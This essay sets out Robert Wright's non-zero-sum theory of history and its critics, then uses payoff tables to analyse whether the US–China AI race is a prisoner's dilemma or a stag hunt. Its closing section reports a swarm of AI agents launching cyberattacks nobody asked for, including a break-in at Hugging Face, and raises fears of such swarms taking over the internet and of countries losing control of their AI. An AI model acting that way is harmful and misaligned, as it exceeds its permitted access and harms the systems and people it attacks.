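# Robert Wright's Non-Zero-Sumness and the US–China AI Race

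## What non-zero-sumness means and how Wright says it drives history

Robert Wright is an American journalist who writes about evolution, religion and world affairs. In *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny* (2000), he argues that biological evolution and human history both tend towards more complexity and wider cooperation, because both keep producing situations in which the parties can win together or lose together. In a PBS interview, *Does History Have A Purpose?* (2000), he called the direction of history "in some sense an extension of human nature". He has since applied the argument to the debate over AI and China, most fully in *The God Test* (2026).

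### Linked fortunes

Wright takes the terms "zero-sum" and "non-zero-sum" from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the book's introduction, *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001), he credits the distinction to the field's founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses, while in a non-zero-sum game the sides' fortunes are partly linked, so both can gain or both can lose.

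Wright uses tennis to illustrate both zero-sum and non-zero-sum games. In singles, any point that is good for one player is bad for the other. In doubles, partners win or lose each point together, as he explains in the P2P Foundation's interview excerpt *Zerosum vs. Non-Zerosum Games*. A doubles match therefore involves both kinds of game, and the partners win or lose together only because they face a common opponent.

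A conference report, *Our Non-Zero Future*, records Wright's definition of non-zero-sumness as "a correlation of fortunes for better or worse". The term therefore covers shared losses as well as "win-win" outcomes. The three astronauts stranded on Apollo 13 in 1970 were playing an almost purely non-zero-sum game among themselves, and this would have been true even if they had died. Non-zero-sumness is a potential, and a positive-sum outcome, in which the sides together end up better off, is one possible result. Most real relations are mixed. A merchant and a customer both want the sale to happen, but every dollar off the price is a dollar gained by the customer and lost by the merchant.

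### Why joint gains go uncollected

Suppose a potter and a weaver in different towns, who have never met, agree to swap a pot for a blanket by post. Each values their own product at 1 and the other's at 3. Each must decide whether to send their parcel without knowing what the other has done. The potter's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Weaver sends | Weaver keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Potter sends** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
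| **Potter keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The two payoffs add up to 4, 2 or 0 depending on the cell, so the potter and the weaver can gain or lose jointly. But the potter does better by keeping the pot, whatever the weaver does. If the weaver sends, the potter gets 3 by keeping and 2 by sending. If the weaver keeps, the potter gets 0 by keeping and loses 1 by sending. The weaver faces the same payoffs, so two sensible people end up with nothing when they could have had 2 each.

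This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The cell where both keep is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The idea is older than its famous story about prison sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, had a couple of colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950.

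Wright stresses two barriers to realizing potential gains: lack of communication and lack of trust. Repeated interaction can lower both. The book's first appendix, which the blog post *Trust and Communication* (2002) quotes at length, draws on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas between the same players. In the parcel example, suppose that people never trade again with someone who has cheated them. Cheating then yields 3 once, while honest trade yields 2 every time, so honesty yields more on average if the chance of a further exchange is above one in three. Axelrod's work showed how cooperation could evolve among vampire bats, even though they don't negotiate, and Wright adds that it could also hold together a small band of hunter-gatherers who see each other daily.

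It does much less for people who will never meet. A person who buys shoes doesn't know everyone who helped make them. Wright argues that exchange on that scale needs explicit communication and what he calls "technologies of trust", usually laws backed by a government.

Suppose such a law adds a fine of 2 to the table for anyone who takes a parcel and sends nothing back. Keeping the pot when the weaver sends now yields 1, which is worse than the 2 from honest trade. If the weaver keeps, keeping the pot is still the better reply. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, a game in which each side's best reply is to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect if the other defects. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if all stay at their posts, though any of them may run off after a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, calls the game a prototype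 of the social contract. It has two equilibria, a good one and a poor one, and the remaining problem is whether the players trust each other to cooperate. Talking helps here, whereas in the original game a promise to send the pot was worth nothing because breaking it gave a higher payoff.

Communication also matters to Wright because of a point he got from the game theorist Thomas Schelling, that honest communication never makes sense in a purely zero-sum game. If people share a lot of honest information, they presumably have some interest in common. Wright takes this as a clue to why writing, printing and telecommunications appear so regularly when societies grow.

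### From rabbit nets to states

Wright reduces history to what he calls a core pattern. A new technology lets people gain by acting together in a way they could not before. To collect that gain, they establish leaders, laws, markets, records, and norms about who deserves fair dealing. These arrangements make society larger and more complex. Such a society invents more technology, so the process starts again from a higher level.

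Wright's simplest case is the Shoshone of the Great Basin, in the arid American West. For most of the year they lived in separate families, without villages, and dug for roots. They also had a net for catching rabbits that was far too big for one family to use. When rabbits were plentiful enough, several families gathered to hunt under a "rabbit boss", forming a new layer of social organisation that lasted until the hunt ended and the families dispersed. The technology made the gain possible, and the temporary office of rabbit boss was the institution that allowed the families to achieve it.

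Larger technologies had more lasting results. Wright told PBS that farming was followed by the chiefdom, a centralised government over several villages. Writing was followed by the ancient state with its bureaucracy. In his account, people built these institutions partly out of an evolved taste for reciprocity and in good part out of vanity, rather than out of public spirit. Vanity matters because competition for status pushes people to invent and trade.

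Wright (2001), in *The Invisible Brain*, the book's fourth chapter, sets the Shoshone beside the peoples of the Pacific Northwest Coast. These were hunter-gatherers too, but they had massive salmon traps, smokehouses and storage cellars, spacious houses, and political leaders, whom anthropologists call Big Men, to direct the work. Their weavers made Chilkat robes with cedar bark from the south and copper from the north. (They also kept slaves, a subject of *Many Seasons Ago*, a 2018 article by David Wengrow and David Graeber, so the gains from all this organisation did not reach everyone.)

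Wright rejects the obvious explanation, that the coast was rich and the desert poor. Population tends to grow until it strains the food supply, so richer land soon has more people to feed. People with spare time also don't automatically use it to get richer. In 1960 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro calculated that the Kuikuru of Amazonia could have doubled or tripled their output of manioc, a starchy root, but they preferred leisure. The Kuikuru had lacked trading partners, and their manioc production shot up when Europeans arrived with goods to exchange.

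On Wright's account, the Northwest Coast had the advantage of density. Adam Smith held that the division of labour depends on cheap transport and communication, and people with primitive technology can get both by living close together, preferably near water. Density also speeds invention, because more people means more chances that somebody has a good idea, which everybody can then use. Wright amends Smith's invisible hand to an "invisible brain" whose neurons are people. He writes that the Northwesterners outproduced the Shoshone not because they had better brains but because "they *were* a better brain".

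He supports this with the archaeological record. He counts one innovation per 20,000 years in the Middle Paleolithic, which ended around 40,000 years ago. The rate rises to one per 1,400 years in the Upper Paleolithic and one per 200 years in the Mesolithic, after 10,000 BC, while population grows throughout. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, since older things survive less often and population and technology could each be driving the other. Wright accepts that the influence runs both ways and makes it part of his theory, in which more people produce more culture, which in turn feeds more people.

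The comparison of land masses is better evidence, because melting ice caps, not culture, separated the populations. Following the economist Michael Kremer, Wright notes that Tasmania's small population fell behind Australia's after the two were cut off, and that Europeans found the Tasmanians without fire-making, bone needles or boomerangs. The Americas, more thinly populated than the Old World, reached farming and chiefdoms several millennia later. The Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania therefore fall in the predicted order, which is suggestive, but four cases is a small sample.

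### What rivalry contributes

Wright argues that zero-sum competition between groups also encourages cooperation within them, because the better-organised group tends to win. States, for example, spread because they beat chiefdoms. He names this competition as one of the main reasons societies have grown more elaborately cooperative over the last eight or ten thousand years. In *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review of the book, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama sees a resemblance to Kant's "asocial sociability", the idea that people learn to live together through their antagonism.

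Cooperation that begins out of need can lead people to treat each other better. In *Nonzero*, a Metanexus essay on the book, Wright recalls that Greek cities of the fifth century BC enslaved and sometimes massacred one another's citizens. They then needed each other against Persia, and gradually came to regard other Greeks as deserving decent treatment. Wright says a common enemy "pushed" them together, whereas commerce "pulls" people together for gain and need not make them hate anyone else. He gives the example of a Japanese minivan, whose buyers have a reason not to bomb the people who build it.

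The distinction becomes important once organisation reaches the whole planet. Wright expects the next step at that level, but there is no other planet to fight, so the pressure that built states is missing. He offers two replacements, trade and common danger from something other than an enemy, such as environmental disaster or economic collapse. For the second, he cites an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who divided boys at a summer camp into two groups and had them compete for prizes. This led to a riot, and to slurs and fistfights even after the competitions ended. Sherif then gave both groups shared problems, including a broken-down truck and a failed water supply. Hostility fell sharply and some of the boys became lasting friends. The result is encouraging, but the quarrel was recent and the adults running the camp controlled both the prizes and the emergencies. Wright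 himself says only that it is something to build on.

Wright goes on to forecast global governance. Each earlier threshold moved authority upwards, from family to village to chiefdom to state, and he expects nations to give up appreciable parts of their sovereignty to supranational bodies, though not to a single world government. The World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund are already parts of the system he has in mind. In *Technology and Interdependence*, a lecture at Stanford, Wright (2003) also pointed to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. De Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (2001), in *A Cosmic History of Globalization*, the record of a Carnegie Endowment event, report his view that states would still need to threaten force but might seldom use it.

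Wright saw a particular danger in the step to global institutions. Through most of history, badly run societies lost out to their neighbours, and the general trend survived local blunders and tyrants. But a badly designed global institution has no neighbour to replace it. Wright told PBS that this made the present "a uniquely dangerous point in history", and advised giving such institutions no more power than they need.

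### Genes, cells and a global brain

The shorter, biological part of the book applies the same reasoning to life before people. Like the Apollo astronauts, the genes in one organism mostly survive or perish together, so natural selection, without any foresight, favours genes that work together to maintain the organism. The same shared interest links the parts of a cell and the cells of a body. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside other cells, and now neither the mitochondria nor their host cells do well alone. Competition also matters, since the genes in a genome cooperate in competition with other genomes. Wright concludes that, given enough time, more complex animals were very likely to appear, and eventually one clever enough to have technology. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould disputed this.

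Together, the two halves describe cells joining into brains and brains joining into societies. Wright takes this idea further by drawing on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a mid-twentieth-century Jesuit theologian. Teilhard saw telecommunications as a nervous system for humanity, spoke of a "brain of brains" and a "noosphere", or thinking envelope of the Earth, and expected history to culminate in what he named Point Omega. Wright finds Point Omega obscure and jokes about it, but he keeps the idea of a global brain. In its modest form, this is the invisible brain of the Northwest Coast on a planetary scale, with people and computers exchanging information and dividing labour. He calls the question of whether it might be conscious "non-crazy", because nobody can observe consciousness from outside.

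Wright's argument about purpose is more careful than its reputation, because he offers evidence of purpose and denies that it is proof. A river has a direction but no purpose, whereas a plant keeps growing towards the light when conditions change by processing information about where the light is. Wright takes this persistence and the information processing behind it as the marks of a purposeful system, and he finds both in natural selection. It restores flight or intelligence after losing them, and it "learns" about the environment through the success and failure of genes. His account of technology, trust and institutions does not depend on this argument.

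### How likely is "destiny"?

Wright is more confident in some claims than in others. In the Metanexus essay he calls it "almost inevitable" that natural selection would eventually produce a species about as intelligent as ours, and that social organisation would grow to a planetary scale once cultural evolution had gathered momentum in the late Stone Age. He says "maybe" to the idea of a larger purpose.

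The "destiny" in Wright's subtitle is less than certain. He writes in the book's introduction that a poppy seed's destiny is to become a poppy, though some seeds end up on bagels. Humanity could also fail to reach its destiny, since we could, in his words, "blow up the world". The strong can exploit the weak within a non-zero-sum game, and Wright claims only that mutual benefit has outweighed such losses over the long run. Even a stable global order could give people more freedom and privacy or less, and the route to it could be fairly smooth or involve enormous loss of life. He thinks history has no fixed direction on these matters and people have to choose.

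## Objections to Wright's thesis and the evidence on them

Most of Wright's critics accept that living things and societies have grown more complex, but they dispute what caused the growth and whether we can infer anything about the future from it.

### The drunkard and the wall

Stephen Jay Gould argued that complexity could grow without anything pushing it. In *The Accidental Creationist*, a New Yorker essay adapted from the book, Wright (1999) describes Gould's image of a drunk staggering along a pavement between a brick wall to the south and the street to the north. The drunk is as likely to lurch one way as the other, but he can't go through the wall, so sooner or later he ends up in the street. The wall stands for the least complexity a living thing can have. Life began close to that minimum, so some lineages were bound to become more complex, even if steps towards simplicity were just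 as common.

If a crowd of drunks starts at the wall and takes equal steps north or south at random, bouncing back whenever they hit it, they will be about 8 steps from the wall on average after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. The average keeps rising, and the leader is much further out, because the wall blocks movement south, even though nobody prefers north.

A rising average or maximum therefore can't settle the dispute, which depends on whether lineages already well away from the wall get simpler as often as they get more complex. If they do, Gould is right. Wright describes the disagreement in much the same way, but he thinks natural selection increases complexity more often than it reduces it.

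Gould reasoned that climates and sea levels change at random, so species adapting to them should also change at random. Wright answers that an animal's surroundings consist largely of other living things, whose average complexity has risen, as Gould accepted. He argues that this produces positive feedback, in which adaptations in one species favor new adaptations in others. The bombardier beetle, for example, mixes chemicals from two compartments into a scalding spray and aims it at attackers. The spray was of no use until other animals had adapted to eating beetles, and skunks and one species of mouse have since evolved ways of making the beetle spray harmlessly before they eat it.

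Wright's best evidence comes from Harry Jerison, who studied the brains of fossil mammals at UCLA. In North America, the brains of carnivores and the herbivores they hunted grew relative to their bodies over tens of millions of years. The brains of comparable herbivores in South America showed almost no such growth. Wright overstates the contrast by saying that these herbivores faced no predators, since South America had giant flesh-eating birds and marsupial-like hunters. Still, this is the right kind of test, because it follows animals that were already well above the minimum level of complexity and compares them with others under different pressure. The evidence is limited, however, to brains on two continents.

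Gould (2001), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, said that much of evolution runs towards simpler bodies. Tapeworms, for example, do very well by being simple. Brandon and McShea, in *The Missing Two-Thirds of Evolutionary Theory*, warn against assuming that whatever is complex must be well adapted, or that whatever is well adapted must be complex. Wright has shown that something pushes complexity upwards in some lineages, but not that it outweighs simplification across life as a whole.

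The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne raised a different objection in *Creationism For Liberals*, his New Republic review of Wright's later book *The Evolution of God*. Coyne thinks evolutionary arms races contradict a theory built on joint gains because they are zero-sum, with every improvement in cheetahs a loss for gazelles. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Wright has always argued that competition between groups does much to produce cooperation within them. But Coyne's point does mean that conflict drives much of the change described in the biological half of *Nonzero*.

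### Is it a truism?

Andrew Berry, who reviewed *Nonzero* for the London Review of Books, thinks Gould's wall explains some of the growth in complexity but needn't explain all of it. Something may also have actively driven complexity upward, but Berry complains that Wright offers too little evidence that anything did.

Berry concludes that "cooperation leads to complexity" is little more than a truism, because anything made of many parts needs parts that work together. A mammal can't stay healthy unless its liver cells cooperate, and a city can't last unless its people do, but this doesn't explain why people built cities. This is a fair criticism of the book's looser statements. The book also makes a stricter claim, that the chance of a joint gain comes first and people then build institutions to collect it. That claim is worth testing because it could be false, since the institutions might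 have come from conquest instead.

Berry also says that Wright overlooks trade-offs. Complex organisms breed slowly because their bodies take a long time to assemble, while bacteria can reproduce in minutes. HIV is about as simple as biology gets, yet it kills people. Complexity is therefore one way of surviving among others, with no general advantage. This counts against the idea that evolution favours complexity as such, but less against the idea that some lineage would become complex.

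Another objection is that history ran only once, so we can't check whether it would turn out the same way again. Wright responds by treating separate continents as separate runs, and he points out that people invented cities independently in the Middle East, China and Central America. Farming is stronger evidence. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people in about a dozen separate regions domesticated plants and animals and settled in villages, which is hard to attribute to chance.

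However, all of them did so after the climate stabilised at the end of the last Ice Age, so these separate cases shared an outside trigger. Berry adds that even a real regularity doesn't identify its cause. The later steps were also less regular. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) examined 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BC. In 23 per cent of them, no state covering at least 100,000 square kilometres had formed by AD 1500. Among the rest, the most common delay between farming and such a state was two thousand years.

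### The elephant's trunk

The psychologist Steven Pinker liked the book. In a letter to Wright in Slate's *The Book Club*, he agreed that organisms and societies grow more complex because those that team up and specialise compete better, but he rejected the word "destiny". He argued that natural selection's only "goal" is replication, and that cooperation is one of many things that help, along with speed, size, sharp senses and weapons. He pointed out that nobody calls weapons our destiny, even though they have become deadlier throughout history.

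Pinker thought human intelligence was no more "in the cards" than an elephant's trunk, since anything possible is nearly certain to evolve given enough time. Big brains use a lot of energy and are dangerous to carry, and most lineages never became intelligent. Our ancestors lived in groups, hunted, had hands, and saw in colour and in depth. Pinker suggested that the benefits of a large brain may not outweigh its drawbacks without that rare combination of traits.

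Wright replied that an elephant's trunk doesn't start anything, whereas intelligence starts cultural evolution, which then develops on its own. He added that people have compared the internet to a giant brain but never to a giant trunk. His reply is a good reason to give intelligence a special place in the story, but it doesn't show that intelligence was likely to evolve, which was Pinker's question.

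Wright argued in his 1999 essay that natural selection keeps reinventing useful things. Eyes evolved dozens of times and flight at least three times. The ingredients of human intelligence are also found in different species. Chimpanzees fish for termites with twigs, vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and leopards, and male dolphins form coalitions of coalitions. Wright expects that some species would eventually have combined these ingredients. He compares this to a lottery, which will have a winner even though any particular player needs great luck to win.

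Coyne replies in *Robert Wright* (2009), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, that our level of intelligence evolved only once, so the argument from repeated invention doesn't apply to it. Flying fish can glide, but it doesn't follow that evolution must produce fish that truly fly. Wright notes that the biologists William Hamilton and Edward O. Wilson shared his view. But "almost inevitable" is an informed guess, because nobody can work out the odds from one case, especially as any creature asking the question must live on a planet where intelligence did evolve.

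Pinker also expects global cooperation to level off where the pleasures of cooperating and of not cooperating balance. In his view, people cooperate as a means to other things they want, such as comfort, sex, friendship and pride, but they also enjoy having more than their neighbours and feeling the "warm glow of ethnic chauvinism". The vanity that drives invention and trade in Wright's account can therefore also limit cooperation, because people who care about relative gains (how much they gain compared with a rival) may turn down a deal that would make both sides richer.

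The claim about a higher purpose is the weakest part of Wright's thesis. Pinker accepts something close to Wright's test of purpose, persistence despite obstacles, but the only goal he finds in natural selection is replication. Coyne says natural selection is what happens when replicators compete, so there is no need to add a designer. He also thinks "function" could replace "purpose" wherever Wright uses it, without implying intent. Wright kept defending the idea, for instance in his 2016 essay *Evolution and Higher Purpose*.

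### More than one stable outcome

Fukuyama admired the book and shares Wright's belief that history has a direction. Of the objections to Wright's thesis, his matters most for policy. He argues that Wright sometimes writes as if game theory gives each problem a single cooperative solution, when most games have several equilibria and players can get stuck in a poor one.

The potter and the weaver from the parcel game show how. If they expect to trade many times, and each refuses to deal with a cheat, then honest trade is an equilibrium. But so is keeping everything. Someone who sends a pot to a partner who never sends anything just loses the pot. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and what differs is what each expects of the other. (Fukuyama's own example is the prisoner's dilemma played once. It has only one equilibrium, a bad one, so it shows that outcomes can be poor without showing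 that there are several.)

Even when people cooperate, they can do so on different terms. Suppose two towns would both gain from a common set of trading rules. Under the first town's rules, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Under the second town's rules, the payoffs are reversed, and without common rules both get 0. Either set of rules is an equilibrium, since a town that abandons it alone falls to 0. Both outcomes are also positive-sum, so a theory of joint gains can predict that the towns will agree on rules, but not whose rules they will be. Fukuyama similarly points out that a dictatorship and a constitutional democracy can both supply public goods, but that it makes an enormous difference to people which one they live under.

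He also gives the example of China, which economists have argued spent the better part of a millennium in a "low-level equilibrium trap", never getting much beyond subsistence. According to The New Republic review, Wright answers cases like this by calling the stagnation a "caprice of history" and treating Eurasia as a whole as the unit that advances. This may preserve his claim of a long-run trend, because others in Eurasia kept inventing. But it doesn't help the people in the trap, and, as Wright's own warning about global institutions implies, it no longer works once the unit is the whole planet.

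Fukuyama concludes that Wright's theory "gives no support to his short-run policy preferences". He argues that planetary governance might come only after nuclear war, environmental collapse and epidemics, and that it might then be a giant police state. Wright concedes that the route could be terrible and the result unfree, so they disagree less about the forecast than about how to use it. Fukuyama is right about its use, because a trend that shows up over thousands of years doesn't show what is likely in the next ten. The objection doesn't undermine Wright's way of analysing a situation. One can still ask what two governments stand to gain or lose together and what keeps them from trusting each other, though the answer has to come from the particular case.

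### Ten thousand years of data

Since Wright wrote the book, researchers have built Seshat: Global History Databank, which records the features of past societies in a common format. This lets them run tests that aren't possible with a few well-chosen examples.

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, used the Seshat databank to compare 414 societies from 30 areas, sampled every hundred years from as early as 9600 BC to as late as 1900. In each of ten world regions, they chose one area where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. They grouped 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, infrastructure, writing and money. The single weighted combination of the nine that best captured the differences between societies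 accounted for 77.2 per cent of the variation. Societies with larger populations also tended to have more layers of government, more kinds of public works and more developed writing.

To check that the result wasn't specific to one region, the study left out each region in turn and predicted its societies from the rest of the world. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the typical score was 0.62. Scores ranged from 0.91 for North America to 0.08 for Southeast Asia, which had only eight societies to predict.

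This supports Wright's view that societies on different continents developed along similar lines. Complexity generally rose, though large falls were frequent and long flat stretches separated sudden jumps. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) sorted 271 societies from a version of the same databank and found two broad types, which also suggests that complexity rose in jumps rather than smoothly.

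The databank also allows a rough test of Gould's drunkard's-walk argument. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (2021) reports that rises in social complexity appear to be more common than falls, as one would expect if something were pushing societies toward complexity. For societies, the evidence therefore favours Wright's thesis over a random walk.

The evidence gives less support to Wright's account of what drives societies to become more complex. In a 2022 study, Turchin and colleagues tried to predict the size, levels of hierarchy and government specialisation of 373 societies in 35 areas from conditions a century earlier. They tested 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. The productivity of farming and how long a society had practised it both helped predict these outcomes, as did warfare, measured by the range of military technology in use. The strongest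 predictor was the joint spread of iron and cavalry. Markets, money, irrigation and public goods had no consistent effect.

The researchers scored each model on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for every extra cause, and judged that a model scoring more than 10 points worse than the best had essentially no support. Models that combined farming with trade, public goods and similar causes, but left out war, scored between 23 and 63 points worse than the best.

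In their equation for the size of societies, the arrival of both iron and cavalry adds 0.32 to a scale on which each whole point means a tenfold increase, so a society roughly doubles in size within a century. Growth then slows and stops at a new level. The largest empires followed this pattern, staying at around 3 million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years until gunpowder. This looks more like Pinker's levelling off than a steady climb, though each plateau was higher than the last.

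One might object that large states cause wars as well as result from them. The researchers answer that stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, which then spread to states. But their method shows only that one thing regularly came before another, so some unmeasured factor could still have caused both.

The data partly support Wright. They are consistent with his view of competition between groups. They also give some support to his idea of an "invisible brain", because military technology advanced with world population and closeness to the main communication routes, not with the size of any one state. Better-organised governments also raised farm output slightly, which is a small example of the feedback he describes.

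The data give no such support to the idea that the gains from trade and shared works built large societies by themselves. In a companion study, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) traced both social complexity and belief in gods who punish cheats to warfare and resources. Such belief looks like one of Wright's technologies of trust. These findings are awkward for Wright's forecast that trade and common danger will take over from war at the planetary level. The researchers found no effect of trade, and they didn't test common danger.

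This evidence supports only cautious conclusions. The measure of markets records only whether a society had places for trade, and the data stop around 1900, before most of the trade Wright has in mind. The evidence also comes largely from one source, Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research that applies mathematical models to history, lists eight quantitative works on social complexity, and six of them use Seshat.

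More complex societies aren't necessarily kinder either. In *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, Basava (2025) compared 73 societies using a separate set of ethnographic and historical records. Larger and more centralised societies were not clearly more or less likely to kill enemies indiscriminately. Wright's claim is narrower, that people treat others better when they need them, and Basava's measures of population and government don't test that.

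## Whether the AI race is a zero-sum game

The rivalry over AI can be non-zero-sum without giving either government a reason to cooperate. A prisoner's dilemma is also non-zero-sum, yet each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Most disagreement about the AI race is about payoffs, especially what a country would gain by racing while its rival held back, and what would then happen to the rival.

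### One choice, two sets of payoffs

Suppose the United States and China can each race to build the most powerful AI as fast as possible, or pace themselves so that safety work can keep up. The payoffs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Each cell lists the US payoff first.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

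This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the potter and the weaver's single exchange. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced.

These payoffs include the risk of accidents when both countries race, but not when only one does. A country racing alone could also lose control of its AI systems. Suppose that risk cuts its payoff from 4 to 2.5.

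| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **US races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country now does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is pacing or racing, so the game has become a stag hunt. Let *p* be the chance that the other side paces. Pacing then yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*) on average, and racing yields 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Pacing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that thinks the chance is 60 per cent will race, even if it believes that both countries would be better off pacing.

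How bad it is to be left behind also matters. If a country that paces alone gets −10 instead of 1, the game is still a stag hunt, but pacing has the higher expected payoff only if the other side is more than 96 per cent likely to pace.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

So far, each country cares only about its own payoff. If they also care about relative gains, each subtracts *k* times its rival's payoff from its own. In the stag hunt, pacing together is then worth 3 − 3*k* to each side, and racing alone is worth 2.5 − *k*. Once *k* exceeds 0.25, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Smaller values of *k* still make pacing harder to justify. At *k* = 0.1, a country needs to be about 78 per cent sure that the other will pace for pacing to be the better choice, up from 67 per cent when *k* is zero.

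At *k* = 1 the game is strictly zero-sum, because the two adjusted payoffs add to zero in every cell. Pacing together and racing together are both worth 0, so the two countries gain nothing by pacing together instead of racing. A catastrophe that hurt both countries equally would also be worth 0. Few people who call the race zero-sum can mean that neither government would mind such a catastrophe.

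Scholars of international relations argued over relative gains long before the AI race. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), held that states turn down profitable deals because a partner that gains more may later become a stronger enemy. Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this worry matters most when there are only two states. When there are many, a state that refuses a deal falls behind all those that accept it. Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), argued that states have to watch the gap between them if the stronger side could gain more from a war than it would lose by fighting. Otherwise, they can cooperate despite the gap.

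Snidal's argument gives little reassurance here, because only two countries are near the front in AI. Powell's is more useful because it treats *k* as a result of circumstances, not as a fixed desire to beat the other side. On this view, how much each government should mind the other's gains depends on whether either could use a lead in AI to dominate the other.

### The case for staying ahead

American officials have suggested that the AI race could be zero-sum. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he wanted to keep the US lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China getting ahead as the "biggest risk" on AI in a June speech (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and warned in September that "nothing else would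 matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

Taken literally, these remarks describe a zero-sum game. But in November Bessent outlined a dialogue with Beijing on testing advanced models and reporting serious incidents, with no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). By Schelling's point about honest communication, two governments with no shared interests would have no reason to tell each other about their accidents, so the administration evidently sees some shared interest despite its slogans.

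Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has made a much fuller case for a lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain a military advantage, then offer the benefits of AI to countries that support it. He explained the danger behind this proposal in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works many times faster than people. A state whose army owned this "country" could outwit any state without one. It could also repress its own people more thoroughly, because today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Together, these two powers could produce a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow.

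Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat of this kind because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and high-tech surveillance. He adds that the Chinese people would probably suffer most. He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would deter an attack, since powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A state might also use AI to take over through propaganda and surveillance, leaving no clear moment to retaliate. He doesn't expect other defences to work either, unless the defender has comparable AI. Because each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leading country might keep extending its lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

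This argument rests on the payoff for pacing while China races, which Amodei thinks is terrible and perhaps permanent, so it doesn't require anyone to want China to do badly. When that payoff is bad enough, as in the example with −10, even a small chance that China races makes holding back a mistake. Members of his coalition would share chips and the benefits of AI with each other and deny chips to adversaries, and he hopes that the whole world will eventually join. That would be a positive-sum outcome on terms the democracies had set, which brings back Fukuyama's question of whose rules everyone ends up with. Amodei also wants limits on the democracies, including a ban on using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

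### How much slowing a lead allows

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified.

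The plan still has to fit his view of China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. In the tables' terms, a country that is ahead can pace alone for a while without falling behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the American lead at several months or more and argued that better policy could extend it to 12–24 months. It warned that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate.

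Writers disagree about whether that is enough time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, thinks the US can pace its research and stay ahead because its main advantage is computing power, about nine times China's, which would outlast a few lost months of research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause research first, to show China that the US was serious, and resume it slowly if talks failed. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down at all, partly because China already leads in models that anyone can download and modify. They disagree about how long the American lead would last and how long it would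 take to make very powerful AI safe. The second question matters more, and nobody knows the answer to it.

An agreement would be hard to verify. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's admission that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since training an AI is much easier to hide than a missile silo. If a government can't tell whether its rival is pacing, it has little basis for being two-thirds sure that it is, let alone 96 per cent.

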